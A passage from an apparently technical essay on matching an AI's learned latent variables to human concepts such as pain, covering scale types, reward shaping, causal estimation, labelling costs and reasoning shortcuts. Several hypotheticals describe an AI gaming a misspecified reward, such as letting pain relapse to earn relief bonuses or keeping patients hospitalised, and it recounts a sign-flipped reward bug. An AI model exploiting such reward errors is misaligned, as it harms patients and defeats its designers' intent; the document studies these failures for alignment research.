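- Total pain requires a common unit but not a common zero point. Adding 5 to all of A's scores changes the totals to 12 and 13, which leaves the verdict as it was.
- The worst pain on the ward requires comparable levels. On the original scales the staffing change raises the worst pain from 4 to 6. After adding 5 to A's scores, it appears to lower the worst pain from 9 to 7.

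If both patients share a scale, stretching it unevenly does not change which of them is worse off, but it can change which of two pairs of patients has more total pain. Two patients at pain 5 have a total of 10, compared with 9 for one patient at 0 and another at 9. Squaring each score changes the totals to 50 and 81, so the second pair now has more pain. The same reversal can occur when adding up one patient's pain over two days, which involves no chance and no comparison between people.

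### What each kind of scale can support

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether this was possible, using a loudness scale as its main example, and came no closer to agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed classifying scales by the transformations that leave them usable. Suppes and Zinnes added absolute scales, such as counting, which allow no change to the numbers.

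| Scale | Permitted changes | What it supports | Guarantee that leaves this freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabeling | Whether two values are equal | Natural-latent uniqueness |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Order, medians | Elementwise reparametrization, if the map is continuous and the coordinate and direction are known |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Means, comparisons of differences | Permutation, sign and scale, if the coordinate and direction are known |
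| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Statements such as "twice as much" | The same, if the zero point is also known |
| Absolute | None | Any numerical statement | Exact recovery |

A scale type describes a single quantity, so this classification does not cover swaps and mixtures. One has to rule them out before asking what kind of scale a pain coordinate provides.

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth stays the same under every permitted change of scale. In one of their examples, the ratio of two days' temperatures is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius, so "1.10 times as hot" is not meaningful for either scale. "The drug halves the pain" is not meaningful on an interval scale either, because adding 2 to every score turns a fall from 6 to 3 into one from 8 to 5. "This drug relieves twice as much pain as that one" is meaningful on such a scale, because it compares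 differences, and the added constant cancels.

The zero point also matters when the number of patients depends on the choice. Suppose one policy leaves two patients at pain 4, a total of 8, and another leaves five patients at pain 1, a total of 5. If the AI's coordinate is p + 3, the totals become 14 and 20, and the ranking reverses because the shift adds 3 for every patient. The second policy still has the lower mean, 4 against 7.

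The scale type alone doesn't determine which calculations are acceptable. Suppes and Zinnes point out that whether an operation is acceptable depends on the whole statement containing it. On an interval scale, one can safely add values to compare means, but not to compare the sum of two days' temperatures with a third day's temperature. Stevens allowed that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, although the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using Stevens's scale types to design statistical software. They say this practice ignores both the old criticisms and later work in data analysis. Testing each value claim directly is therefore safer than classifying the latent variable by scale type and looking up which operations are permitted.

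### Rewards over many steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward at each step. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ < 1 once for every step of delay. The judgement of value here is the choice of policy, and some changes to the reward don't affect that choice.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found that one can multiply the reward by a positive constant and also add a term derived from any "potential" function Φ of the state. The addition for moving from state s to state s′ is

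γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the reason. When the additions are summed along a sequence of states, the contributions of the intermediate states cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s_T is the state after T steps. If Φ is bounded and the process never ends, the term for s_T shrinks to zero. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

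Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is −10p. An AI that brings a patient's pain from 3 to 0 gets an extra reward of 30. If the pain returns to 3 at the next step, the AI loses 27, so the discounted total is 30 − 0.9 × 27 = 5.7. If the pain instead stays at 3 for both steps, each step adds 3, and the total is also 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. The AI therefore gains nothing from the addition by letting the pain return in order to relieve it again. Individual steps in such a loop can still earn positive additions, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. An engineer who included the bonus for relief but left out the penalty for relapse would reward the AI for letting the pain return and relieving it again.

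Adding a constant to every reward is potential shaping with a constant potential, so the zero point of the pain scale doesn't matter if the process runs forever, but it does if the AI can influence when the process ends. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where no further reward follows, and a nonzero constant breaks this rule. Suppose an AI receives a reward of −p for each day a patient spends in hospital, where p is the patient's pain. If the coordinate is p − 5 instead of p, the reward becomes 5 − p, and the AI gets more reward by keeping a patient whose pain is below 5 than by discharging them.

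Ng and colleagues also showed that any other change to the reward may lead to a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. In a known environment, many more changes preserve the optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues characterize all of them. A new reward preserves the optimal policies exactly when one can assign each state a value such that the previously best actions score exactly that value and all other actions score less. An action's score is its expected new reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

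They also describe the general question in the same terms as the invariance test. Reward functions form a group if a source of data cannot distinguish them, and an application tolerates the ambiguity if all the reward functions in each group lead to the same result.

An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose that on one ward a drug leaves patients with pain 0 or pain 8, with equal probability, while untreated patients always have pain 6. The true reward is minus the resulting pain, so the drug is worth −4 on average and no treatment is worth −6. Now suppose a learned reward swaps the rewards for the drug's two outcomes, giving −8 for pain 0 and 0 for pain 8. The drug's average is still −4, so it is still the better choice, and no choices by a perfectly rational expert on that ward could reveal the mistake.

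On a second ward, the drug works for 90% of patients. Its true value rises to −0.8, but the learned reward gives it 0.9 × (−8) = −7.2, which is worse than −6. The learned reward scores the drug lower the more often it works, so the AI withholds it. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards learned from a broad class of data, including optimal behaviour, can be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old one's. This strong result depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

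### Latents that serve only to sort cases

Many judgements about a policy rest on an estimate of a treatment's effect. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask when a learned variable can replace the true one in such an estimate. They call a set of learned variables causally valid for a calculation g if g gives the same result with the learned variables as with the true ones.

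The average treatment effect usually fails this test when the treatment or the outcome is itself a latent. Suppose each extra milligram of a drug lowers pain by 2 points, so the effect is −2. If the AI's dose coordinate is α₁ times the dose and its pain coordinate is α₂ times the pain, the estimated effect becomes

(α₂/α₁) × (−2)

With α₁ = 10, this is −1 if α₂ = 5 and +1 if α₂ = −5, and in the second case the drug appears to cause pain. A nonlinear scale can also change the sign of the average effect, even when higher values still mean more pain. For example, a drug that replaces a certain pain of 5 with an even chance of 0 or 9 has an average effect of −0.5 on the original scale and +15.5 on the squared scale.

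A confounder, by contrast, influences both the treatment and the outcome. Illness severity is a confounder if sicker patients are more likely to get the drug and also suffer more pain. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and that 20% of the mildly ill and 80% of the severely ill get the drug.

| Illness | Average pain with the drug | Average pain without it |
|---|---|---|
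| Mild | 1 | 2 |
| Severe | 6 | 8 |

Treated patients have an average pain of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5, and untreated patients have 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. The drug therefore seems to raise pain by 1.8 points. To adjust for severity, we compare treated with untreated patients within each group and then average over the groups. The differences are −1 and −2, so the drug lowers pain by 1.5 points on average.

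This calculation uses severity only to sort patients into groups, so labelling the groups 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 17 and −4 gives the same answer. Yao, Huang and colleagues prove more generally that any invertible transformation of a confounder leaves the adjusted effect unchanged if the treatment and the outcome are observed directly. Several confounders can also stay mixed together if the mixture determines them all and one adjusts for the whole mixture.

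The same freedom applies to an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no causes with the outcome. For example, the instrument might be which pharmacist a patient is randomly assigned, if some pharmacists tend to dispense larger doses. When the treatment has a linear effect, one can estimate it by dividing the instrument's covariance with the outcome by its covariance with the treatment. An invertible change to the instrument leaves this ratio the same, as long as the transformed instrument still covaries with the treatment.

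Mixing a confounder with variables that do not belong in the adjustment can bias the estimated effect. In a simulation, Yao, Huang and colleagues corrupted a well-recovered confounder by adding small multiples of two other variables, both partly caused by the outcome. The corrupted version still explained 94% of the variation in the true confounder. Across their models, the bias tracked T-MEX, a score that counts such unwanted dependence, but showed no clear relation to the share of variation explained.

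Losing part of a confounder can bias the estimated effect of a treatment. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (Cao, 2026) studies this problem in compressed versions of patients' medical records. Omitting a rare diagnosis adds little to the error in reconstructing a record, so a network trained to reconstruct records may drop it. But the diagnosis may strongly affect both the treatment and the outcome. Cao proves that the resulting bias can be arbitrarily large even when reconstruction is almost perfect, and that no training objective based on the records alone can certify that a compressed version keeps enough information.

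In one of Cao's simulations with 3,000 patients, the compressed records omitted a rare confounder, and confidence intervals for an indirect effect of the treatment contained the true value only 2% of the time. Reconstruction error did not reveal the problem, but a simple predictive check detected it in every run.

A latent that only sorts cases needs the right cells but not the right labels, so natural-latent uniqueness can be enough for it.

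### Value claims and the ambiguities they survive

In the table, "yes" means that changing the latent while keeping the utility function fixed never changes the claim's verdict, whatever the set of options. "No" means that it can change some choice. Every column except the last applies the same change to all patients.

| Value claim | Swapped with dose | Reversed | Mixed with dose | Stretched by an increasing function | New unit and zero point | Separate unit for each patient |
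|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient should have less pain, with certain outcomes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One patient should have less expected pain | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One patient's pain should match an earlier video of that patient | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two patients should be in equal pain | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every patient should have less pain | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
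| The worst pain on the ward should be lower | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total pain should be lower, with a fixed number of patients | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Total pain should be lower, with a varying number of patients | No | No | No | No | New unit only | No |

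## Removing the ambiguities that matter with labels, shared observations and interventions

Before attaching a value claim to the AI's latent, we must remove the ambiguities that can reverse the claim. The remaining candidates all fit the observables equally well, so choosing between them takes information about particular cases. We can ask a person to label some cases with their own value of the latent, compare how the human's and the AI's models interpret the same documents, or change one latent and see which of the AI's coordinates respond.

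### What each ambiguity costs

Suppose the AI's ten latents match the human's ten one-to-one, but nobody knows which matches which. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, possible pairings, so identifying the correct one takes log₂(10!), or about 21.8, bits of information. If each latent's sign is also unknown, that adds one bit per latent, for a total of about 31.8. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so determining the pairing and signs in every possible case would take at least 32 such questions.

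One labelled case can settle the whole pairing of coordinates with latents, and all the signs, if the human gives the true values of all ten latents for one patient and those values differ in size and none is zero. Suppose the value for pain is 3.7 and one of the AI's coordinates is −3.7. Since no other latent has a value of that size, the coordinate is pain with its sign reversed.

If a coordinate's units and zero point are unknown, checking whether it measures pain takes two more patients. A straight line fits any two points, so it takes a third patient to rule out a wrong pairing. Suppose three patients have pain levels p of 0, 2 and 5. A coordinate with the values 1, 5 and 11 fits the formula 2p + 1. A coordinate with the values 3, 4 and 9 fits no straight line in p, so it must measure something else.

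An affine map of ten latents has 100 unknown numbers in its matrix and ten in its shift. Each fully labelled case gives ten equations, so 11 cases determine all 110 numbers, provided no single linear equation in the latents holds for all 11.

The discrete pain level P has 24 possible relabelings, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits. Labelling one patient at each of three levels fixes three of the codes, and the fourth follows by elimination. If patients arrive at random and the four levels are equally common, covering three levels takes about 4.3 labelled patients on average. It takes more if some levels are rare.

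| Ambiguity | What is missing | Labelled cases that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Order and signs of ten latents | 31.8 bits | One, if the values differ in size and none is zero |
| Order, signs, units and zero points of ten latents | 21.8 bits and 20 numbers | Three in general position |
| Affine map of ten latents | 110 numbers | 11 in general position |
| Relabeling of four pain levels | 4.6 bits | Three, at different levels |
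| Relabeling of the 16 joint states of pain and dose | 44.3 bits | 15, in different states |
| A separate curve for each of ten latents | Ten functions of one variable | Enough to cover each latent's range |
| Any invertible map of ten latents | Ten functions of ten variables | Enough to cover every combination of values |

In the last two rows, no finite number of labels is enough unless the functions are reasonably smooth. Suppose five values of each latent are enough. If each latent has its own curve and the pairing is known, five patients can cover five values of all ten latents at once. If the map can mix the latents in any way, covering every combination takes 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, patients.

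A good identifiability theorem therefore reduces the number of labels needed. The theorem for discrete latents described earlier cut the possible relabelings of pain and dose from about 21 trillion to 1,152, which lowers the number of patients who must be labelled from 15 to four. Three of them must differ from one another in both pain and dose, and the fourth must have the same pain as the first and the same dose as the second. Pain is then the coordinate on which the first and fourth patients have the same code.

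Someone who cares only about pain needs even less information. Finding which of the ten coordinates tracks pain, and whether it rises or falls as pain increases, takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. In the affine case, pain is a weighted sum of the AI's ten coordinates plus a constant. Finding the ten weights and the constant still takes 11 patients, but each needs only a pain label.

If the value claim concerns expected pain, the labels don't have to be numbers, because the unit and zero point are irrelevant. Nine suitably varied pairs of patients, with equal pain within each pair, determine the weights up to a common factor. Comparing two patients, one in more pain than the other, then determines the sign of that factor.

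### Labelling the right patients

A formula can fit every label perfectly and still be wrong if the labelled patients are too similar. Suppose the AI's two coordinates are z1 = 2p + 3d − 1 and z2 = p − d, where p is pain and d is drug dose. The correct formula for pain is (z1 + 3z2 + 1)/5. Three labelled patients are enough to find it if one has no pain and no drug, another has pain 1 and no drug, and the third has no pain and a dose of 1.

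Now suppose that none of the labelled patients is on the drug. The simpler formula (z1 + 1)/2 predicts their labels perfectly, but for patients in general it equals p + 1.5d. An AI that minimized this formula would accept more pain in exchange for a lower dose, as in the earlier examples of mixing. Labelling another thousand patients who weren't on the drug would not reveal the mistake.

A similar problem, called concept leakage, occurs in image models. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a network that learns to recognize the shape and size of a white figure from full labels for both. The figure is always at the centre of the picture during training. When it is off-centre at test time, the network's outputs for shape and size can be used to predict, better than chance, which corner it is near.

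Labels can also be wrong. Suppose someone asks which of two patients is in more pain, and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and so giving the wrong sign. Taking the majority of nine independent answers reduces that chance to about 2%.

That calculation assumes all the questions are equally hard. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a flipped preference label as the result of a separate step that comes after the person's real intention, with a probability that varies from case to case. If people misjudge some patients more than half the time, perhaps because those patients smile through their pain, collecting more answers about them only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

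### Turning one knob at a time

Labels can't separate two latents that always vary together. If every patient gets a dose in proportion to their pain, a coordinate that tracks the dose predicts pain perfectly. An intervention that changes only the dose would show which of the two the coordinate tracks.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso use interventions to explain when a human name may be transferred to a machine's variable. They imagine giving a person a set of knobs, one for each factor the person has a name for, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the pain knob and watches which variable moves. In their definition, a variable is aligned with a factor if it meets two conditions:

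- If that factor stays fixed, the variable doesn't change even when someone forcibly changes the other factors.
- As the person turns up the factor's knob, the variable's average either always rises or always falls.

The first condition rules out mixtures such as p + d. Marconato and colleagues show that it is equivalent to disentanglement but argue that it isn't enough, because a variable that depends only on pain may still shuffle the pain levels, as the earlier code 2, 0, 3, 1 does. The person could find the right variable but would struggle to predict its value at the next pain level.

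A reversed scale meets both conditions, so a variable can qualify for the label "pain" and still fall as pain rises. Anyone who attaches a value to the variable also needs to record whether it rises or falls as pain increases.

The variables a person can adjust have to match that person's own concepts, which may differ from the factors that produced the data. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a colour-blind observer who can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that produced an image. They also note that doctors and patients need different concepts in an explanation. A variable that matches a doctor's concept of pain, for example, may not match the patient's.

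Matching latents to recovered coordinates takes few interventions if each knob changes only one latent. For ten latents, an experimenter can give each a different four-digit binary number, from 0001 to 1010, and run four experiments. Each experiment corresponds to one digit position, and the experimenter turns up the knobs for all latents with a 1 in that position. A coordinate that moves only in the second and fourth experiments therefore matches latent 0101, and the direction of movement gives the sign. This works even if every scale is stretched.

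An affine mixture takes more work because turning up one knob by one unit reveals only one column of the matrix. With ten knobs, the experimenter needs ten experiments and a baseline.

Such interventions aren't available on a real ward, because changing the dose also changes the pain, and it would be wrong to hurt a patient to see which coordinate moves. An engineer could edit a video instead, but the result would depend on whether the edited face expresses pain as real faces do.

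Comparing groups of patients may be a practical alternative, because recording which group a patient belongs to is usually much easier than measuring the patient's pain. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove, without assuming a particular form for the generative model, that comparisons between classes of observations can identify hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough. When the conditions don't hold everywhere, their results can still guarantee the recovery of some concepts.

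### Comparing two readings of the same document

If the human's and the AI's models can both take the same reports as input, we can build a translation table without asking anyone to label patients. For the report "a little sore", the human's model might assign pain level 1 and the AI's model might assign code 0 to its latent. Three reports at different levels are enough to translate all four codes.

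The human's model now supplies the labels, so any mistakes in that model end up in the table. In the earlier example, half of the patients at level 3 said their pain was 2. If the human's model treats those reports as accurate, the table matches the AI's latent to stated pain.

The table is unnecessary when each level has a different frequency. Suppose 40% of reports are at level 0, 30% at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. Isomorphic latents divide the reports into the same groups, so the AI's code for level 0 must be the one it gives to 40% of them. In the original ward the four levels are equally common, so the frequencies can't be used to match codes to levels.

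In Wentworth and Lorell's account, agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutation

Philosophers have long argued that structure alone determines very little. In 1927 Bertrand Russell claimed that science can describe the unobservable world only up to isomorphism, so we know the pattern of relations among hidden things but nothing else about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* entry, M. H. A. Newman objected in 1928 that any collection with the right number of things has a given structure under some relation.

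We can prove this by pairing each thing in the collection with one thing in the structure, then defining a relation that holds between two things exactly when the original relation holds between their partners. For example, if we know only that some relation puts four patients in order, we have learned only that there are four patients, because all 24 possible orders exist as relations, whether or not they have anything to do with pain.

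One could try to avoid this by keeping the words for observable things and replacing each theoretical term with "something". The result is called the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. For example, "Pain makes patients grimace, and morphine reduces it" becomes "There is something that makes patients grimace and that morphine reduces."

Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that a theory's Ramsey sentence adds little to the theory's observable predictions beyond a claim about how many things exist. If the theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence follows by logic alone, provided that the world contains the right number of things.

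The encyclopedia entry describes several replies. Worrall and Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content but think this is enough for a form of realism. Melia and Saatsi would keep words such as "extended", which apply to both observable and unobservable things, and suggest requiring the "something" to be a natural or causally significant property. Demopoulos responds that keeping such words still yields only observational content and a claim about how many things there are. He adds that theories can make significant claims about unnatural relations too.

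Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the dispute. On the first, we know only that suitable relations exist, so we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know a particular structure up to isomorphism, so we know a lot about how things are related but not which things they are.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about language, which Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, explain through his example "A cat is on a mat." Putnam invents the words "cat*" and "mat*", whose reference depends on the facts:

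- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, they refer to cherries and trees.
- If a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, they refer to cats and mats.
- In every other case, they refer to things that make the sentence "A cat* is on a mat*" false.

"A cat* is on a mat*" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as "A cat is on a mat", although it is often about cherries. Putnam proved that such examples exist in general. So deciding which sentences are true doesn't settle what their words refer to, just as predicting every report doesn't settle which code stands for severe pain.

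An obvious response is to add a theory of reference, which might say that "cat" refers to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, and that one can reinterpret "causes" along with all the other words.

David Lewis thought that the world itself limits the possible interpretations, because only a few classes of things have boundaries that follow objective similarities and differences. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he also discusses a more modest way to fix reference. If we already have a language whose words refer to fairly definite things, we can use it to introduce new terms by description.

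### How far the joint distribution helps

The natural-latent approach takes this more modest route, with the observables in the role of the older language. Wentworth and Lorell connect each latent to the observables through a joint distribution, so having the right number of values isn't enough. For example, a patient's season of birth has four values, as the pain level does, and we can suppose they are equally likely. But if neither the report nor the chart contains any information about the season, it fails the redundancy condition by 2 bits.

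The two conditions exclude all but one of the variables that can be read from the chart. The ward has 16 possible charts, one for each combination of pain and dose, and there are about 10.5 billion ways to sort them into groups. Each grouping defines a variable, but only the grouping by pain level is natural over the report and the chart. Choosing it from a list of all the groupings would take about 33 bits, while translating its codes still takes 4.6 bits.

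The drawback of this answer to Newman is that an exact natural latent contains only what is already in the report. Demopoulos and Friedman concluded something similar about structural knowledge. If a patient keeps some pain out of every document, no natural latent over those documents will include it.

Putnam's "just more theory" objection has less force against a translation table. An engineer who runs the AI on a report and writes down the resulting code is recording the program's output for that input, not giving the AI another sentence to interpret. One can still ask what the engineer's word "report" refers to, but that question arises for everything people say.

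The answer to Newman fails if the human and the AI don't share any observables. Suppose an AI has learned only from two observables, a temperature log and a record of plant growth. If each reveals the season exactly and they have nothing else in common, the season is a natural latent with four equally likely values. Its entropy and errors are the same as those of the pain level, so someone who knew only these facts about the AI's latent couldn't tell whether it represented pain or the season.

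The human and the AI often don't see the same complete documents. Suppose the human reads only reports and the AI reads only charts. Each document determines the pain level, so we can still build the table if we know which report and chart belong to the same patient.

The human and the AI can see different documents, but someone has to know which ones concern the same case. This matching can contain some errors. If the hospital has randomly shuffled the names on a tenth of the charts, 92.5% of patients at the human's level 2 have the correct code, and 2.5% have each of the other codes. A few patients at each level would usually be enough to find the translation. But if the hospital has shuffled all the names, every code is equally common at every level, so the table doesn't show which code corresponds to which level.

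### Correct actions from the wrong concepts

Labeling what an AI should do often takes less work than labeling its latents. A driving dataset, for example, may record whether the car should stop without recording why. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies what goes wrong when neuro-symbolic systems learn concepts from such labels. In these systems, a neural network extracts concepts from an input, and logical rules use those concepts to choose an output.

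In the paper's main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can learn to report every pedestrian as a red light and still make the car stop whenever it should. The paper calls this a reasoning shortcut. If the same network drove an ambulance that was allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, then in an emergency it would treat a pedestrian as a red light and keep going.

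Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts by listing the functions from true concepts to learned ones that give the correct output in every training example. Pedestrians and red lights may each be present or absent, so there are four kinds of scene. The car may go only when both are absent, so the network must recognize that scene correctly. It can report each of the other three scenes as any of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

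Training on the ambulance task as well reduces the number of solutions to four. The network must now recognize a scene with only a red light, since that is the only scene in which the car must stop and the ambulance may go. It can still confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light. Labelling one scene of each of these two kinds removes the remaining shortcuts.

More data of the same kind may not help. Marconato and colleagues had networks learn three yes-or-no concepts from the parity of their sum, meaning whether an even or odd number of them were true. The training data included all eight combinations of the concepts. They trained three kinds of system until each had produced 30 networks that predicted the parity almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned a shortcut.

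None of the networks learned a shortcut when each learned concept was forced to depend only on its own true concept. One way to enforce this is to use the same network for each concept. If that network reversed one concept, it would reverse all three and always give the wrong parity.

This restriction isn't always enough. In another test, networks had to add two handwritten digits but saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. A network could read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every training sum right. Even with separate concepts, one kind of system had an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums but 0.2 for the digits. An F1 score combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system reports.

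A second task sometimes works as well as concept labels. In a smaller test with three pairs of digits, a system called DeepProbLog scored 0 at recognizing the digits when it learned only their sums, 37.6 when it learned only their products, and 99.8 when it learned both.

Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on frames from real driving videos, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The first row below gives its scores when it learned only from the correct actions.

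| Training | F1 score for actions | F1 score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The concept labels greatly improved the concepts but made the actions slightly worse. They didn't help with left turns because annotators had wrongly marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many examples, and the systems learned to do the same.

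Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review the later research on these shortcuts. They conclude that task accuracy can't reveal a shortcut and that changing the neuro-symbolic architecture isn't enough to avoid one. Finding effective remedies that need little annotation remains an open problem.

### A truth direction without a sign

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to find what a language model treats as true without using labels. The method gives the model two versions of a question, one answered "yes" and the other "no". It then trains a probe, a simple function of the model's internal activations, to assign each version a number between 0 and 1. The two numbers should add up to 1, and one should be close to 0.

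A probe that gives 1 to the true version and 0 to the false one meets both requirements, but so does a probe that gives the reverse. Telling them apart takes one more bit, which a single labelled question would supply if the probe were perfect. If the probe answers 80% of the questions correctly, nine labelled questions reduce the chance of choosing the wrong sign to about 2%, as they did for the error-prone answers about pain.

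Besides the sign, the feature that the probe tracks is also ambiguous. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana". A probe could give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version when the word is present, and the reverse when it is absent. It would meet both requirements perfectly without depending on the truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that such a word can create another feature that differs between the two versions, and the probe may find that feature. This can happen even though the word itself is the same in both versions and would be expected to cancel out when the method compares them.

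Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, compared the method with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most and ignores consistency. The two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that the consistency requirement does little to single out truth.

If ten features could meet the search criteria, finding the one for truth and its sign would take about 4.3 bits, the same as finding pain among ten coordinates. The labelled questions would also have to separate truth from the other features. If the true answers in the sample were exactly those to questions ending with "banana", no number of labels from that sample could distinguish truth from the presence of that word.

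### A reward with the wrong sign

Even a correct sign can be reversed later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training a language model to write text that people rated highly. The model instead learned to write the text that people would rate lowest.

The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and a penalty that normally kept the model close to ordinary language, so the text remained fluent. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced gibberish. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent.

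Collecting more human ratings would not have prevented the failure, because the ratings weren't at fault. A check has to cover the signal that trains the model, for example by confirming that a clearly good text receives a higher reward than a clearly bad one. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggest letting any labeller who sees something wrong stop the training, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to stop an assembly line.

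## Allowing for approximation error

Real data rarely satisfy the mediation and redundancy conditions exactly, and no finite sample reveals the exact distribution that an identifiability theorem assumes. Someone attaching a human value to a latent needs to know how inaccurate the latent can be when the conditions only nearly hold.

### From bits to wrong guesses

When two latents are natural only to within some error, Wentworth and Lorell call them approximately isomorphic, meaning that each has bounded entropy given the other. The bound is ε_med + 2ε_red, so if both latents have mediation and redundancy errors of 0.01 bits, each has at most 0.03 bits of entropy given the other.

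A number of bits is not an error rate. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of one variable equals the other with high probability. For discrete latents it does, by a classical result called the Hellman–Raviv bound. If e is the probability that the best guess of Λ from Λ′ is wrong, then

e ≤ ½ H(Λ|Λ′)

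To prove it, take one value of Λ′ and let m be the probability of the most likely value of Λ given that value of Λ′. Guessing this most likely value of Λ fails with probability 1 − m.

- If m is at least ½, the remaining entropy is at least that of a yes-or-no variable with probabilities m and 1 − m. As m goes from ½ to 1, that entropy falls from 1 to 0 along a curve that bulges upwards, so it never drops below the straight line 2(1 − m).
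- If m is less than ½, no value has a probability above m, so the entropy is at least log₂(1/m), which is also greater than 2(1 − m).

Either way the chance of a wrong guess is at most half the entropy, and averaging over the values of Λ′ gives the bound.

At 0.03 bits, then, the best guess is wrong at most 1.5% of the time, and usually less often. When the nurse enters a random pain level for one patient in a hundred, the chart leaves 0.076 bits of P unknown. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3.8%, but the actual rate is 0.75%, because a quarter of the random entries are correct by chance.

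The bound applies to the average across patients, so an average of 0.03 bits could mean that nothing is missing for 97% of patients and a whole bit is missing for the other 3%. Errors can also add up across successive translations. If the AI's latent leaves 0.03 bits of a nurse's concept unknown, and the nurse's concept leaves 0.03 bits of the patient's concept unknown, the AI's latent may leave 0.06 bits of the patient's concept unknown.

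Measuring error in bits also doesn't capture how bad a mistake is. Suppose one latent doesn't distinguish pain level 0 from 1 or 2 from 3, and another doesn't distinguish 0 from 3 or 1 from 2. Each leaves exactly one bit of P unknown, but the first leads to mistakes of one level and the second to mistakes of up to three.

### A state that almost never occurs

Suppose there is a fifth pain level, agony, that affects one patient in a thousand, and the other four levels remain equally common. Both documents record it, but the AI's latent gives patients in agony the same code as patients at level 3. About one in 250 patients with that code is in agony, so the latent leaves 0.0094 bits of the pain level unknown. Whichever codes the AI gives these patients, failing to register a state of probability 0.001 leaves at most about 0.011 bits unknown, which is the entropy of whether a patient is in agony.

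The AI's latent also passes the check for natural latents with very little error. Each document determines it, and once it is known the documents share only 0.0094 bits, a sixth of the redundancy error in the coin example. So the human's pain level and the AI's version without agony are both approximately natural, and they are approximately isomorphic to each other.

Suppose the human considers agony 10,000 times as bad as pain level 1. The ordinary levels contribute an average of about 1.5 units of badness per patient, and agony contributes 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Agony then accounts for most of the badness the human wants to prevent, but the AI's latent does not register it.

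We can include the stakes in the error bound. An AI that acts on its best guess of Λ loses nothing when the guess is right. If a wrong guess costs at most R, the expected loss is at most

R × ½ H(Λ|Λ′)

With R = 10,000, keeping this loss below 0.1 requires a conditional entropy of at most 0.00002 bits. That bound is far stricter than anything in the coin example, and probably too strict to verify from ordinary data.

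A more practical remedy is to measure the entropy on a sample that includes many of the important cases. If the sample has equal numbers of patients at level 3 and in agony, the same latent leaves one full bit of uncertainty. But this requires knowing which rare state to look for, since a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody in agony.

### Stating a precision

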